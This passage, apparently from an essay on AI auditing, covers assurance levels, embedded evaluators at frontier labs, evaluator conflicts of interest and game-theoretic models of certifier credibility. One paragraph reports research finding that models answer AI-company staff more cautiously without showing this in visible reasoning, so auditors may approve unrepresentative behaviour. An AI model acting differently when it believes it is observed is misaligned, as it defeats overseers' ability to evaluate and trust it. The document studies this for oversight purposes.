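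A reader also needs to know how thorough an audit was. In January 2026 researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make audits of frontier developers comparable. They defined these audits as rigorous checks by outsiders who have deep and secure access to the developer's unpublished information. Audits at every level would cover the developer's claims about safety and security, not a brokerage's choice of funds.

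AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system. A reader can conclude from it that qualified outsiders examined the system during a certain period and reached the stated verdict. It is weaker evidence that the verdict still holds after an update, or that the auditors would have noticed deliberate deception by the developer. AAL-4 would support both of those conclusions because it calls for continuous verification that can withstand deception. AAL-2 and AAL-3 justify intermediate degrees of confidence. The proposal's backers noted that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

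An attestation can link such a grade to a particular answer only if the auditor names the pipeline version it examined. Otherwise, the company or its supplier decides which pipeline fingerprints the favourable grade covers.

A customer may not see the same behaviour the auditor saw, even if the model's fingerprint matches. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Krywko explains that the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the identity presented to the model. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. An auditor could therefore approve a model after seeing unusually careful behaviour, and the chip would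 correctly report that the customer was using the same model.

### Access on the developer's terms

A developer that doesn't pay for an assessment can still influence it by deciding what the assessor may see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed the tests in twelve African evaluation projects and who controlled the computers, data, funding and model access they needed. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling those resources were at most partly independent. The paper counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasted, but counted credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own because the provider may be able to withdraw them.

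Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute first annotated data and later designed tasks. No published record shows it running a model, though Adan and colleagues do not conclude that it was unable to. They argue that someone who contributes to an evaluation may have no power to repeat it or to challenge how others ran it.

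Leading AI companies have promised outsiders much closer access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. In November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

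The assessors have described some of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use of the models, within agreed limits on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will work on site and give their findings to OpenAI and the public.

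Researchers interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the assessors will not have an employee's access, but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI says the pilot fulfills its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but the accord asks for less than Altman had pledged.

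Apollo's terms give it the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps protect readers. If OpenAI refused to show the assessors part of its training process, Apollo could presumably report the gap, so readers would not assume that part had passed. The right does not give the assessors access to anything OpenAI chooses to withhold.

Embedding auditors in a company can make them more lenient. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This can happen without bribes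 or threats, and the assessor may sincerely believe the lenient verdict.

Chiodo and Edwards also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact evaluators' reports. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Some redaction seems unavoidable, since describing an unfixed security flaw could help attackers, but an outsider cannot tell from a redacted paragraph whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

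### The evaluators' own test of independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to define the independence that the accord left undefined. In 2025 it published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally can examine its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to choose the scope and methods and to decide how to present the results.

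AEF-1 also bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Dave and colleagues add that the standard covers conditional pay and when an evaluator should step aside. These conditions answer many of Desai's questions, and a completed checklist gives a reader more information than the word "independent" alone.

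In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has weaknesses, starting with the checklist's question about employment. It asks whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can answer no, and so can someone considering a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

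Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap with METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He says one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer would be correct, because job talks are not employment. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR apparently made the talks public. If so, a careful reader could have found the conflict there, but someone who read only the checklist answer would have missed it. He also says that a former OpenAI employee contributed to a May METR report evaluating OpenAI, and that the checklist omitted the earlier job.

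AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is in principle broad enough to cover a pending job offer, but evaluators may disagree about what counts as a potential conflict. If the checklist has no specific question and the evaluators mention no job offer, a reader can't tell whether there was none or nobody thought to disclose it. A question about the previous four years would remove much of the doubt without excluding anyone. Excluding all former employees would rule out people who often know best how a company trains and tests its models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, and few people have that expertise without having worked in the industry.

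Bak-Coleman's second criticism is that AEF-1 bars the developer being assessed from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's ownership stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a medical guideline panellist with ties to a maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

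Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI's announcement confirms is one of its four assessors. He reports that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and AEF-1 would require disclosure if Anthropic still holds the stake. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment therefore does not show that Goodfire's work is biased. Conflicts of interest can push an assessment in either direction. A rival that has invested in the assessor might welcome an unduly harsh verdict on OpenAI, while an assessor hoping for more work from OpenAI might be tempted to go easy on it.

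Evaluators' wish for future access is harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose a job and the next invitation if his report is unfavourable, and argues that AEF-1 cannot remove this kind of pressure. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on the danger that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure will avoid findings that might threaten their access. Disclosure helps little, because almost every evaluator who works with frontier developers wants to be invited back. If they all declared this conflict, a reader still couldn't tell which of them had softened a report. A developer could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing several rounds of access in advance, and a legal right of access could do more.

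He also faults AEF-1 for not requiring disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. Philanthropic funding can create a conflict of interest too, though it may look cleaner than payment by developers. A foundation may have no say in an evaluator's findings, but if its founder's fortune depends on the company being assessed, the evaluator has reason to worry that a critical finding could endanger its next grant. A reader told only that a charity paid for the work can't judge how serious this conflict is.

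In most of the arrangements below, the company under assessment controls access, including in cases where somebody else pays.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who controls access | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | The developer | The developer | Its own statement that the system meets its requirements |
| External auditor or evaluator under the White House accord | Normally the company under assessment | The same company | An assessment of whether controls work as intended, for a committee of the board |
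| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | Normally the developer, which has to arrange the audit | Mainly the developer, which is legally obliged to undergo the audit | An annual audit, with legal requirements on publication |
| Assessors for SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Normally the company seeking the certificate | The same company | A report on controls and a certificate, with new tests each quarter |
| Research groups, including those embedded at OpenAI | Donors, investors or the developer, depending on the group and the job | The developer | Research findings, published on agreed terms |
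| CAISI, for the US government | Taxpayers | The developer, by voluntary agreement | A review before release, for the government's use |
| The European Commission's evaluators | Public funds | EU law, with details in the draft regulation | Findings that the regulator can use in enforcement |

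## How much dishonesty can an attestation survive before it is worthless to receivers?

Vendors overlook flaws, auditors grow close to their clients, and a developer can add a fingerprint that no auditor has examined to the approved list. An attestation may still be useful if such failures are rare. How rare they must be depends on what receivers already believed and how sure they need to be before they act.

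Suppose 30 of 100 AI pipelines are sound, but a receiver can't tell which, so her prior that any one of them is sound is 30 per cent. She gains as much from relying on a sound pipeline as she loses from relying on an unsound one, so she relies on a pipeline only if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound. Without more information, she relies on none of them. The firm behind each pipeline wants her to rely on it whether or not it is sound.

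### The firm's best test

Suppose the firm chooses the test that a certifier applies, and the certifier always reports the result honestly. A perfect test would approve only the 30 sound pipelines, and receivers would rely on those approvals. The firm can get 60 pipelines accepted by choosing a laxer test that approves all 30 sound pipelines and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of the approved pipelines are then sound, so receivers still rely on every approval. If the test approved any more unsound pipelines, the chance that an approved pipeline was sound would fall below one half, and receivers would ignore all approvals.

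*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) derived these figures for a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must by law report the outcome to a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Her beliefs are still correct, since half of the defendants she convicts are guilty, as she expects. In the pipeline version, the receiver's beliefs are also correct, but she gains nothing on balance from approvals, because her gains from 30 sound pipelines cancel her losses from 30 unsound ones.

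The best test for the firm treats equally bad pipelines differently, passing some and failing others. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that this is typical. With finitely many actions and states, and leaving aside exceptional cases, a sender gains from commitment only when every rule that is best for it involves chance. They conclude that a school that values committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly. A firm's eagerness to commit to a test is therefore no evidence that the test is strict.

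Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can neither distort nor conceal a result. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find that a sender who can conceal test results can still do as well as a fully committed one under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a response that the sender never prefers to what it would get under the committed rule. Here the receiver can refuse any pipeline that arrives without a result, so the firm gains nothing by hiding a failure. Distortion is more dangerous than concealment, and a leaked key or a compliant auditor makes it possible.

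### The collapse at four-sevenths

In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), the verdict follows the announced rule with probability *c*, and otherwise the sender picks it. The receiver knows *c*, the sender's credibility, but can't tell whether the sender picked the verdict she sees. For an attested AI report, *c* is the probability that nobody with an interest in the verdict chose it.

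A firm that can choose will always choose approval. The 30 sound pipelines therefore pass in any case, and everything depends on how many unsound ones the certifier rejects. Receivers tolerate at most 30 approved unsound pipelines, so the certifier has to reject at least 40 of the 70. If the announced test rejects a fraction *r* of unsound pipelines, and the certifier follows it with probability *c*, the condition is

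70 × *c* × *r* ≥ 40, or *c* × *r* ≥ 4/7.

With full credibility, *r* can be as low as 4/7, which is Kamenica and Gentzkow's answer. At a credibility of 0.8, the firm has to announce a stricter test that rejects 5/7 of unsound pipelines, to offset those it will approve despite the test. At a credibility of 4/7 (about 0.57), the test must be perfect, and below that no test is strict enough. At 0.5, for example, even a perfect test would leave 35 unsound pipelines approved alongside the 30 sound ones. Only 46 per cent of approved pipelines would then be sound, so receivers would ignore the approval.

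So receivers rely on 60 of every 100 pipelines as long as credibility is at least 4/7, and on none if it is lower. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that if commitment benefits the sender at all, a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. They also show that the drop almost never occurs at full credibility, so a slight doubt about an otherwise trustworthy institution is usually harmless.

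The point at which an attestation's value drops depends on the receiver. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) gives a formula for a setting with the same structure, in which an expert advises a client who can't judge the advice. If *q* is the receiver's prior and *b* is the belief she needs before she acts, the lowest workable credibility is (*b* − *q*) / (*b* × (1 − *q*)).

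| Prior that the pipeline is sound | Receiver needs 50% | Receiver needs 80% | Receiver needs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 57% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 0% | 75% | 89% |

An attestation can remain useful despite a good deal of dishonesty if it only has to nudge the receiver. But if she starts out sceptical and has much to lose, which is when she would most want an attestation, almost any dishonesty makes it worthless. The risk also grows with the number of parties behind the signature. Suppose that any one of them could let the firm choose its own verdict, and that each is reliable nine times in ten, independently of the others. With five parties, credibility is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, which is just enough in the original example. With six, it falls to 53 per cent.

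A certifier's average honesty can mislead receivers, because the firm has no need to interfere when its pipeline is sound. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their model to credibility that varies with the facts. Suppose a certifier follows its rule in every sound case but gives in to the firm in half of the unsound ones. It is then honest in 65 per cent of all cases, which looks sufficient, but its approvals are worthless because its credibility in unsound cases is only 50 per cent. Receivers can therefore learn little from a certifier's record on easy cases about how it behaves under pressure.

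The collapse also depends on the interference being hidden. Hu and Lei consider a variant in which the client learns whether the expert was free to manipulate the result. In the pipeline example, receivers would then ignore the verdicts the firm had chosen and rely on 60 per cent of the rest. At a credibility of 0.8 they would accept 48 pipelines in 100, and at 0.5 they would accept 30, with no sudden drop. Attestation similarly reveals some interference. When a measurement fails, the customer can discard that answer and keep her confidence in the others. But if she suspects tampering with the approved list, she will doubt every answer.

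The firm loses everything in the collapse, while the receiver, who was only breaking even, loses nothing. Hu and Lei reach a similar conclusion when the expert sets the prices. Above the critical level, closer monitoring raises the expert's profit, and the client never benefits from the service. Receivers have more at stake when somebody other than the firm sets the test. If a regulator imposed a perfect test, receivers would gain from 30 sound pipelines and lose only from the unsound ones that passed because of interference. If each sound pipeline counts as plus one and each unsound one as minus one, receivers would be 30 ahead at full credibility, 16 ahead at 0.8, and break even at 4/7.

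Real receivers would stop relying on approvals at different levels of credibility. One who needs only a 40 per cent chance of soundness would keep relying on them until credibility fell to 36 per cent. People also don't calculate this precisely. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested related models in the laboratory and found that people responded to commitment in the predicted direction. But some senders showed "commitment blindness", revealing too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not. The 4/7 figure is better read as the point where approvals stop deserving trust than as a forecast of when people will stop trusting them.

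### When lower credibility helps the receiver

Lipnowski and colleagues found that a receiver can be better off with a less credible sender. In their example, a head of state wants a company to invest in the country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The company makes the large investment if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75 per cent, and doesn't invest if it thinks the chance is at most 25 per cent.

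If the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report that is right three times in four. Good news then leads to a large investment and bad news to a small one. The company expects a profit of 1/4, the same as if it made a small investment without reading the report. If the bank resists the leader's pressure only two times in three, the vague report no longer justifies a large investment, so the leader has to commission a fully accurate one. Good news now means a 75 per cent chance of a good economy, even allowing for interference, so the company invests heavily. Bad news is certain to be true, so the company stays out. Its expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank resists any less often, the company stops trusting the report and the leader does best by revealing nothing.

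The company gains because the leader's vague report left some doubt even when the news was bad. After bad news, there was still a one in four chance that the economy was good, and the company kept investing a little. This gain isn't available with the 100 pipelines, because every rejected pipeline is already certain to be unsound and the firm can't make rejections any more informative. A customer with a middle option, such as following an AI adviser with a small part of her savings, might benefit as the company does, but only if the firm responds to her mistrust with a better test. If the test stays the same, more interference just makes approvals less reliable.

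### What a published pass rate proves

Outsiders can often count a certifier's verdicts but can rarely see how it applies its rule. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask what a sender can achieve when receivers see only how often it gives each verdict. They call a rule credible if, given how receivers respond, the sender can't profit by switching to another rule that produces the same frequencies.

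Their first example is a used-car seller with the same numbers as above: 30 good cars in 100, and buyers who need at least an even chance of a good one. The seller earns 2 from selling any car, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. She announces the same rule as before, which passes the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. But she can then secretly fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The pass rate would still be 60 per cent, so if buyers trusted the rule she would sell as many cars as before and keep the good ones. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. No other informative rule would be credible either, because whenever passed cars are better than failed ones, the seller gains by failing some good cars that should pass and passing the same number of bad cars that should fail.

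A school that grades its students fares better. It earns 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one. The school would lose money by passing a weak student in place of a strong one, so employers can believe its grading rule even though they see only the distribution of grades.

A firm's incentive to cheat depends on whether approval is worth more to it for an unsound AI pipeline than for a sound one. If approval is worth less for an unsound pipeline, as for a developer who loses heavily when an approved model fails in public, the firm does not want to swap. If it is worth the same, Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible, but only because the firm is indifferent, and a small extra profit on unsound pipelines would give it a reason to cheat. Like the used-car seller, the brokerage from the earlier example probably gains more from approval when its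 product is unsound, because an adviser that steers customers towards high-commission funds makes more money from being trusted than an honest one does.

Owners of good used cars are the most reluctant to sell, so the cars on offer are worse than average. Economists call this adverse selection. Lin and Liu also study a market in which buyers bid for the cars. A seller who could commit to a reporting rule would reveal every car's quality and sell each one at its full value to buyers. If buyers see only how often she sends each message, no credible rule earns her more than saying nothing.

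A certifier's published pass rate therefore limits what share of its approvals can be sound, but rarely guarantees that any are. If 30 pipelines in 100 are sound and the certifier approves 60, at most half of the approved ones are sound, and possibly none are. If it approves 90, between 22 and 33 per cent of them are sound. A low pass rate is weak evidence of strictness, because a certifier that approves 30 may have picked the 30 sound pipelines or 30 unsound ones. Somebody has to retest some of them to find out which.

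Even the ceiling requires many verdicts. Lin and Liu assume a very large population and show that their results hold approximately for large samples, but auditors of frontier models have only a handful of developers to assess. If each pipeline has a 60 per cent chance of approval, an honest certifier assessing ten will approve eight or more about one time in six by chance, and outsiders could not distinguish that from inflation.

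### Commitment that nobody can see

Some trust roots may be far more reliable than others without being able to show it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for contracts. A borrower offers an interest rate, and a lender decides how much to lend. If the borrower later defaults, a court seizes her assets, so a borrower with more assets has less reason to default and her promises are more believable. In Li's example, when lenders can see a borrower's assets, one with 0.75 or more earns 0.25, while one with 0.1 earns about 0.083. When lenders can't see them, both earn about 0.083, however common wealthy borrowers are.

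The wealthy borrower can't make her better offer, because the poor one would copy it, take the larger loan and default. Nor can the two share an offer that only the wealthy one honours. Lenders would allow for defaults and lend less, so the wealthy borrower would want to offer a lower interest rate in return for being believed, a trade that appeals only to someone who means to pay the interest. A lender who reasoned this way would conclude that the new offer came from a wealthy borrower, and the shared arrangement would break down. Both borrowers are left with the offer that the poorest would make and keep, so stronger commitment gains a borrower nothing extra while it stays hidden.

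Li concludes that disclosure in credit ratings helps only if it rules out the worst case. When a rating groups borrowers into bands, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of the band. If the same held for chips, a grade shared by machines that could withstand physical attacks and machines that could not would give the stronger machines no credit for their resistance.

The analogy is limited because Li models a single contract, not a stream of verdicts. Li also notes that earlier work on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, that private information of this kind does affect the bargain. In the pipeline example, receivers might go by certifiers' average credibility. Suppose half of all certifiers have a credibility of 0.9 and half have 0.3, all announce a perfect test, and receivers can't tell them apart. The average is 0.6, which is high enough for receivers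 to rely on approvals, though they would rely on none if they assumed the worst. Either way, they undervalue the certifiers with a credibility of 0.9. About 81 per cent of the pipelines those certifiers approve are sound, but receivers who go by the average put the figure at 52 per cent.

### What receivers have to know

The receivers in these models all know far more than the brokerage's customer, who has no figure for the credibility of the people behind the attestation. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the prosecutor investigates and that the report is honest. Lipnowski and colleagues' receiver knows the announced rule and how often the sender overrides it. Lin and Liu's buyer sees only how often the seller sends each message, but can work out from her motives how she would cheat. Li's lender knows the range of possible reliability, but not how reliable a particular borrower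 is.

If receivers overestimate credibility, they lose money. Suppose they believe it is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, and the firm knows both figures. The firm announces the test that suits their belief, which rejects 5/7 of unsound pipelines. For every 100 pipelines, receivers expect 30 unsound approvals but get 45, because the certifier applies the test only half the time. Only 40 per cent of approved pipelines are sound, and receivers lose 15, when they would have broken even by ignoring the verdicts. If they believed that credibility was perfect, they would lose 20, because the firm could announce a laxer test and still interfere just as much. Naive receivers go further and treat the rule itself as honest, as some investors do in the rating model in *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025).

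A published pass rate is more useful against this mistake than against the used-car seller's swap. Receivers who believed the certifier's credibility was 0.8 would expect it to approve 60 pipelines in 100, but would see it approve 75. A firm that profits equally from every approval could bring the rate back to 60 only by giving up the extra approvals it gained by cheating. A firm that profits more from unsound pipelines could keep those approvals and reject 15 sound pipelines instead. The rate would then match what receivers expected, but only a quarter of the approved pipelines would be sound.

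## When does a certifier reveal less than it knows?

A certifier can report honestly and still leave receivers poorly informed by publishing less than it found. For example, an auditor who scores an AI adviser at 73 out of 100 might announce only that it passed. Publishing a cruder verdict than the findings allow is called coarsening. In the earlier examples the firm chose the test, but here the certifier decides what to publish and what to charge, announces its rule in advance and keeps to it. Some certifiers coarsen because it earns them more, and others because crude grades can leave the public better informed.

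### A certificate with almost no information

Suppose many firms sell AI advisers whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An adviser of quality 0.6 is worth 0.6 to a buyer. Each firm knows its own quality, but buyers know only the range, so without more information they would pay the average, 0.5. A single certifier can measure quality and charges every firm the same fee. This model comes from *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999). *E-commerce, two-sided markets and info-mediation* (Gaudeul and Jullien, 2005) explains it step by step.

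If the certifier publishes each adviser's exact quality, a firm of quality *t* that pays a fee *p* is left with *t* − *p*. Firms with good advisers gain most from this, so those above some cutoff *x* will pay. Buyers understand that uncertified advisers lie below the cutoff and offer the average of that group, *x*/2. The firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

*x* − *p* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*p*.

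The certifier therefore sells to a share 1 − 2*p* of the firms and earns *p* × (1 − 2*p*). It earns the most at a fee of 1/4, when half the firms certify. It then earns 1/8, a quarter of the advisers' total value.

The certifier can earn four times as much by publishing only that a firm has paid and that its adviser isn't worthless. If every firm pays, a certified adviser sells for the average, 1/2. If buyers believe that any firm without a certificate has quality zero, an uncertified adviser sells for nothing. Every firm will then pay a fee of about 1/2, whether its adviser is perfect or nearly useless, and the certifier takes the whole surplus. Buyers break even and learn almost nothing. Gaudeul and Jullien compare such a certifier to a parasite that both sides would like to be rid of.

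The certifier's profit depends on that belief about uncertified firms. If buyers inferred nothing from a missing certificate, firms would have no reason to pay. Lizzeri's certifier can prevent this by promising to identify a perfect adviser as perfect almost every time, while very rarely revealing the exact quality of any other. The firm with the perfect adviser then pays, and firms just below it want to pay too, because buyers usually can't tell them apart. If buyers expect every firm above *x* to certify, a certified adviser is worth (1 + *x*)/2 on average and an uncertified one *x*/2, so the difference is 1/2 for any *x*. At a fee just under 1/2, firms below the cutoff always want to join, and the cutoff falls to zero. If quality is distributed less evenly, the difference can drop below the fee as the cutoff falls, and the argument may fail.

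The certifier sets a minimum standard when some products would do more harm than good. Suppose quality ranged from −0.5 to 1. A certifier that approved everyone could charge only the new average, 0.25. By approving only advisers above zero, two-thirds of the total, it can charge 0.5 and earn 1/3. A higher standard would only exclude firms whose advisers have positive value. Lizzeri's monopolist therefore reveals only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. A customer who saw that such a certifier had approved an AI adviser could conclude little more than that using it was better than nothing.

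### When the monopolist reveals more

Buyers often know something about a product before it is certified, such as whether the firm has a good adviser. A firm that visibly does won't pay to share a label with mediocre firms, so the certifier has to offer several classes of label to keep it as a customer. Gaudeul and Jullien credit this extension to Guerra. The result also changes when buyers dislike risk. The certifier then publishes exact quality above a threshold and nothing below it, according to *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache, 2003). Buyers value the products above the threshold more when their quality is certain, so the certifier can charge more.

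The flat fee matters too, because a certifier whose fee depends on the grade can publish everything without losing profit, as *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows. In the example above, the certifier could charge each firm a fee equal to its measured quality and still collect 1/2 on average. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies, because fees that rise with the grade encourage agencies to inflate grades beyond what their findings justify. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, where certifiers don't inflate grades, requiring flat fees makes the market less transparent and leaves the certifier's profit unchanged.

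Lizzeri's certifier measures quality directly, whereas auditors often depend on what the client tells them. *Mediation Markets* (Corrao 2023) finds that a certifier that relies on the client often reveals more, because it has to make honest reporting worthwhile for the client. An AI auditor that works mainly from a developer's own documents may therefore have a commercial reason to publish more detailed verdicts than one that runs independent tests, though those verdicts may be less reliable.

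### Crude grades that inform the public

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, instead model a certifier that charges nothing and wants buyers' estimates to be as accurate as possible. Each firm that applies still spends time and effort worth *c*. If grades are exact, the earlier algebra implies that only firms with quality above 2*c* apply. When *c* is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.8, and buyers can't distinguish among the 80 per cent of firms below it. A firm of quality 0.6 would be left with 0.2 if it applied, so it stays uncertified and sells for 0.4, the average quality of that group.

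Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether quality exceeds 0.5. Buyers assign a value of 0.75 to an adviser that passed and 0.25 to any other, and the difference of 0.5 more than covers the cost of applying. Advisers with quality between 0.5 and 0.8 now apply, because buyers value them at the average quality of everyone who passed. Buyers no longer see the exact figures for the top fifth, but they learn which half every adviser belongs to.

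Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure the overall effect by the mean squared error, the average squared gap between a firm's true quality and the buyers' estimate. The error is 2*c*³/3 with exact grades and 1/48 with pass-fail. It is *c*³/6 with "honors" grading, in which firms below *c* fail, firms between *c* and 2*c* get a plain pass, and firms above 2*c* get an exact grade.

| What the certifier publishes | Error when applying costs 0.1 | Error when applying costs 0.4 |
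|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Exact grades | 0.0007 | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Honors grading | 0.0002 | 0.011 |

Pass-fail beats exact grades only if applying costs more than about 0.31, which is over 60 per cent of what an average adviser is worth. When quality is evenly distributed, honors grading beats both. Plain pass-fail can be best when most products are poor and applying is expensive. When most products are good, at some application costs no firm would apply for an exact grade but many would apply for a pass.

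Evidence from environmental labels fits this account. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen concede that governments may mandate labels where quality is easy to measure. But profit can hardly explain the general pattern, because for-profit organisations controlled only 42 of the 363 schemes in the underlying database.

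Coarse grades can also save candidates effort. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) models people who earn labels through effort, where each label must require enough effort to deter weaker candidates from imitating stronger ones. Removing the lowest distinction reduces the effort required of everyone above it, and receivers lose little because the candidates it separated were nearly alike. The same reasoning would favor merging the weakest grades in an AI certification scheme and keeping detailed scores for the rest.

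### A precise test that some firms skip

A developer may not know how its system will perform in an outsider's test. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, study firms that start out knowing no more than buyers and can hide a bad result. Buyers can't see whether a firm without a certificate took the test. A firm can keep its product if the price is too low, and a better product is worth more to the firm that keeps it.

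To follow their mechanism with the same advisers, suppose an unsold adviser is worth half its quality to the firm that owns it. Before any test, it is worth 0.25 to the firm and 0.5 to buyers. If the test is exact, the certifier earns the most by charging about 0.28, and eight firms in nine take the test. Those that score above 0.25 publish the result. The others hide it and sell for 0.25, as do the firms that never took the test. Buyers therefore see exact scores for two-thirds of the advisers and know little about the rest.

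A regulator who wants transparency would have the certifier merge all scores below 0.5 into one grade. An adviser with that grade is still worth 0.25 to buyers, so an untested firm would still rather sell its adviser than keep it. The certifier lowers its fee to 0.25 and sells the test to every firm. Since every firm has been tested, buyers would treat an undisclosed result as the lowest grade, and no firm gains by hiding one. Buyers now see exact scores for only half of the advisers, but their mean squared error falls from 1/48 to 1/96 because the uncertified group no longer includes excellent advisers whose owners had skipped the test.

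The certifier prefers the exact test because it leaves some firms untested, and buyers can't tell a firm hiding a low score from one that was never tested. A firm will pay more for a test if it can hide a low score and still sell at a reasonable price. In this example the certifier collects 1/4 per firm on average under either test, but the exact test saves it the cost of examining the ninth firm. It therefore has only a small financial reason to resist the regulator. The result depends on testing having a cost and on Asseyer and Weksler's assumption that the market settles on the outcome that is best for the certifier. They also caution that transparency isn't the same as welfare, because every product in their model gets sold anyway and testing only adds expense.

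Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Sell Hard Information* that credit ratings have around 20 steps, whereas Energy Star has three possible outcomes and covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market. They also report that unrated bonds made up over half of a leading index of high-yield municipal bonds in 2019. Dishwashers and municipal bonds differ in too many ways for this comparison to do more than illustrate the theory.

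### Hidden results, missing tests and noise

Ali and colleagues also begin with firms that don't know their own quality, but they ask how a certifier can guarantee itself an income even if the market settles on the outcome that is worst for the certifier. An exact test with a high upfront fee is risky, because buyers may expect no firm to take it and so think no worse of a firm without a result. The certifier does better with a noisy test that has many possible scores and a separate fee for disclosure. The chance of a high score tempts firms to take the test. Buyers know this and are suspicious of a firm that discloses no score, so a firm with a decent score pays to disclose it. The certifier profits even though the information is of no use to society. A certifier that gives many different grades may therefore still be using an inaccurate test.

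Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, separate soft information, which a firm already has about its product, from hard information, which only a test can produce. In their model, a monopoly certifier offers a menu of contracts, and buyers see which one each firm picks. Celik and Strausz find that the certifier reveals all the soft information but tests less than it could.

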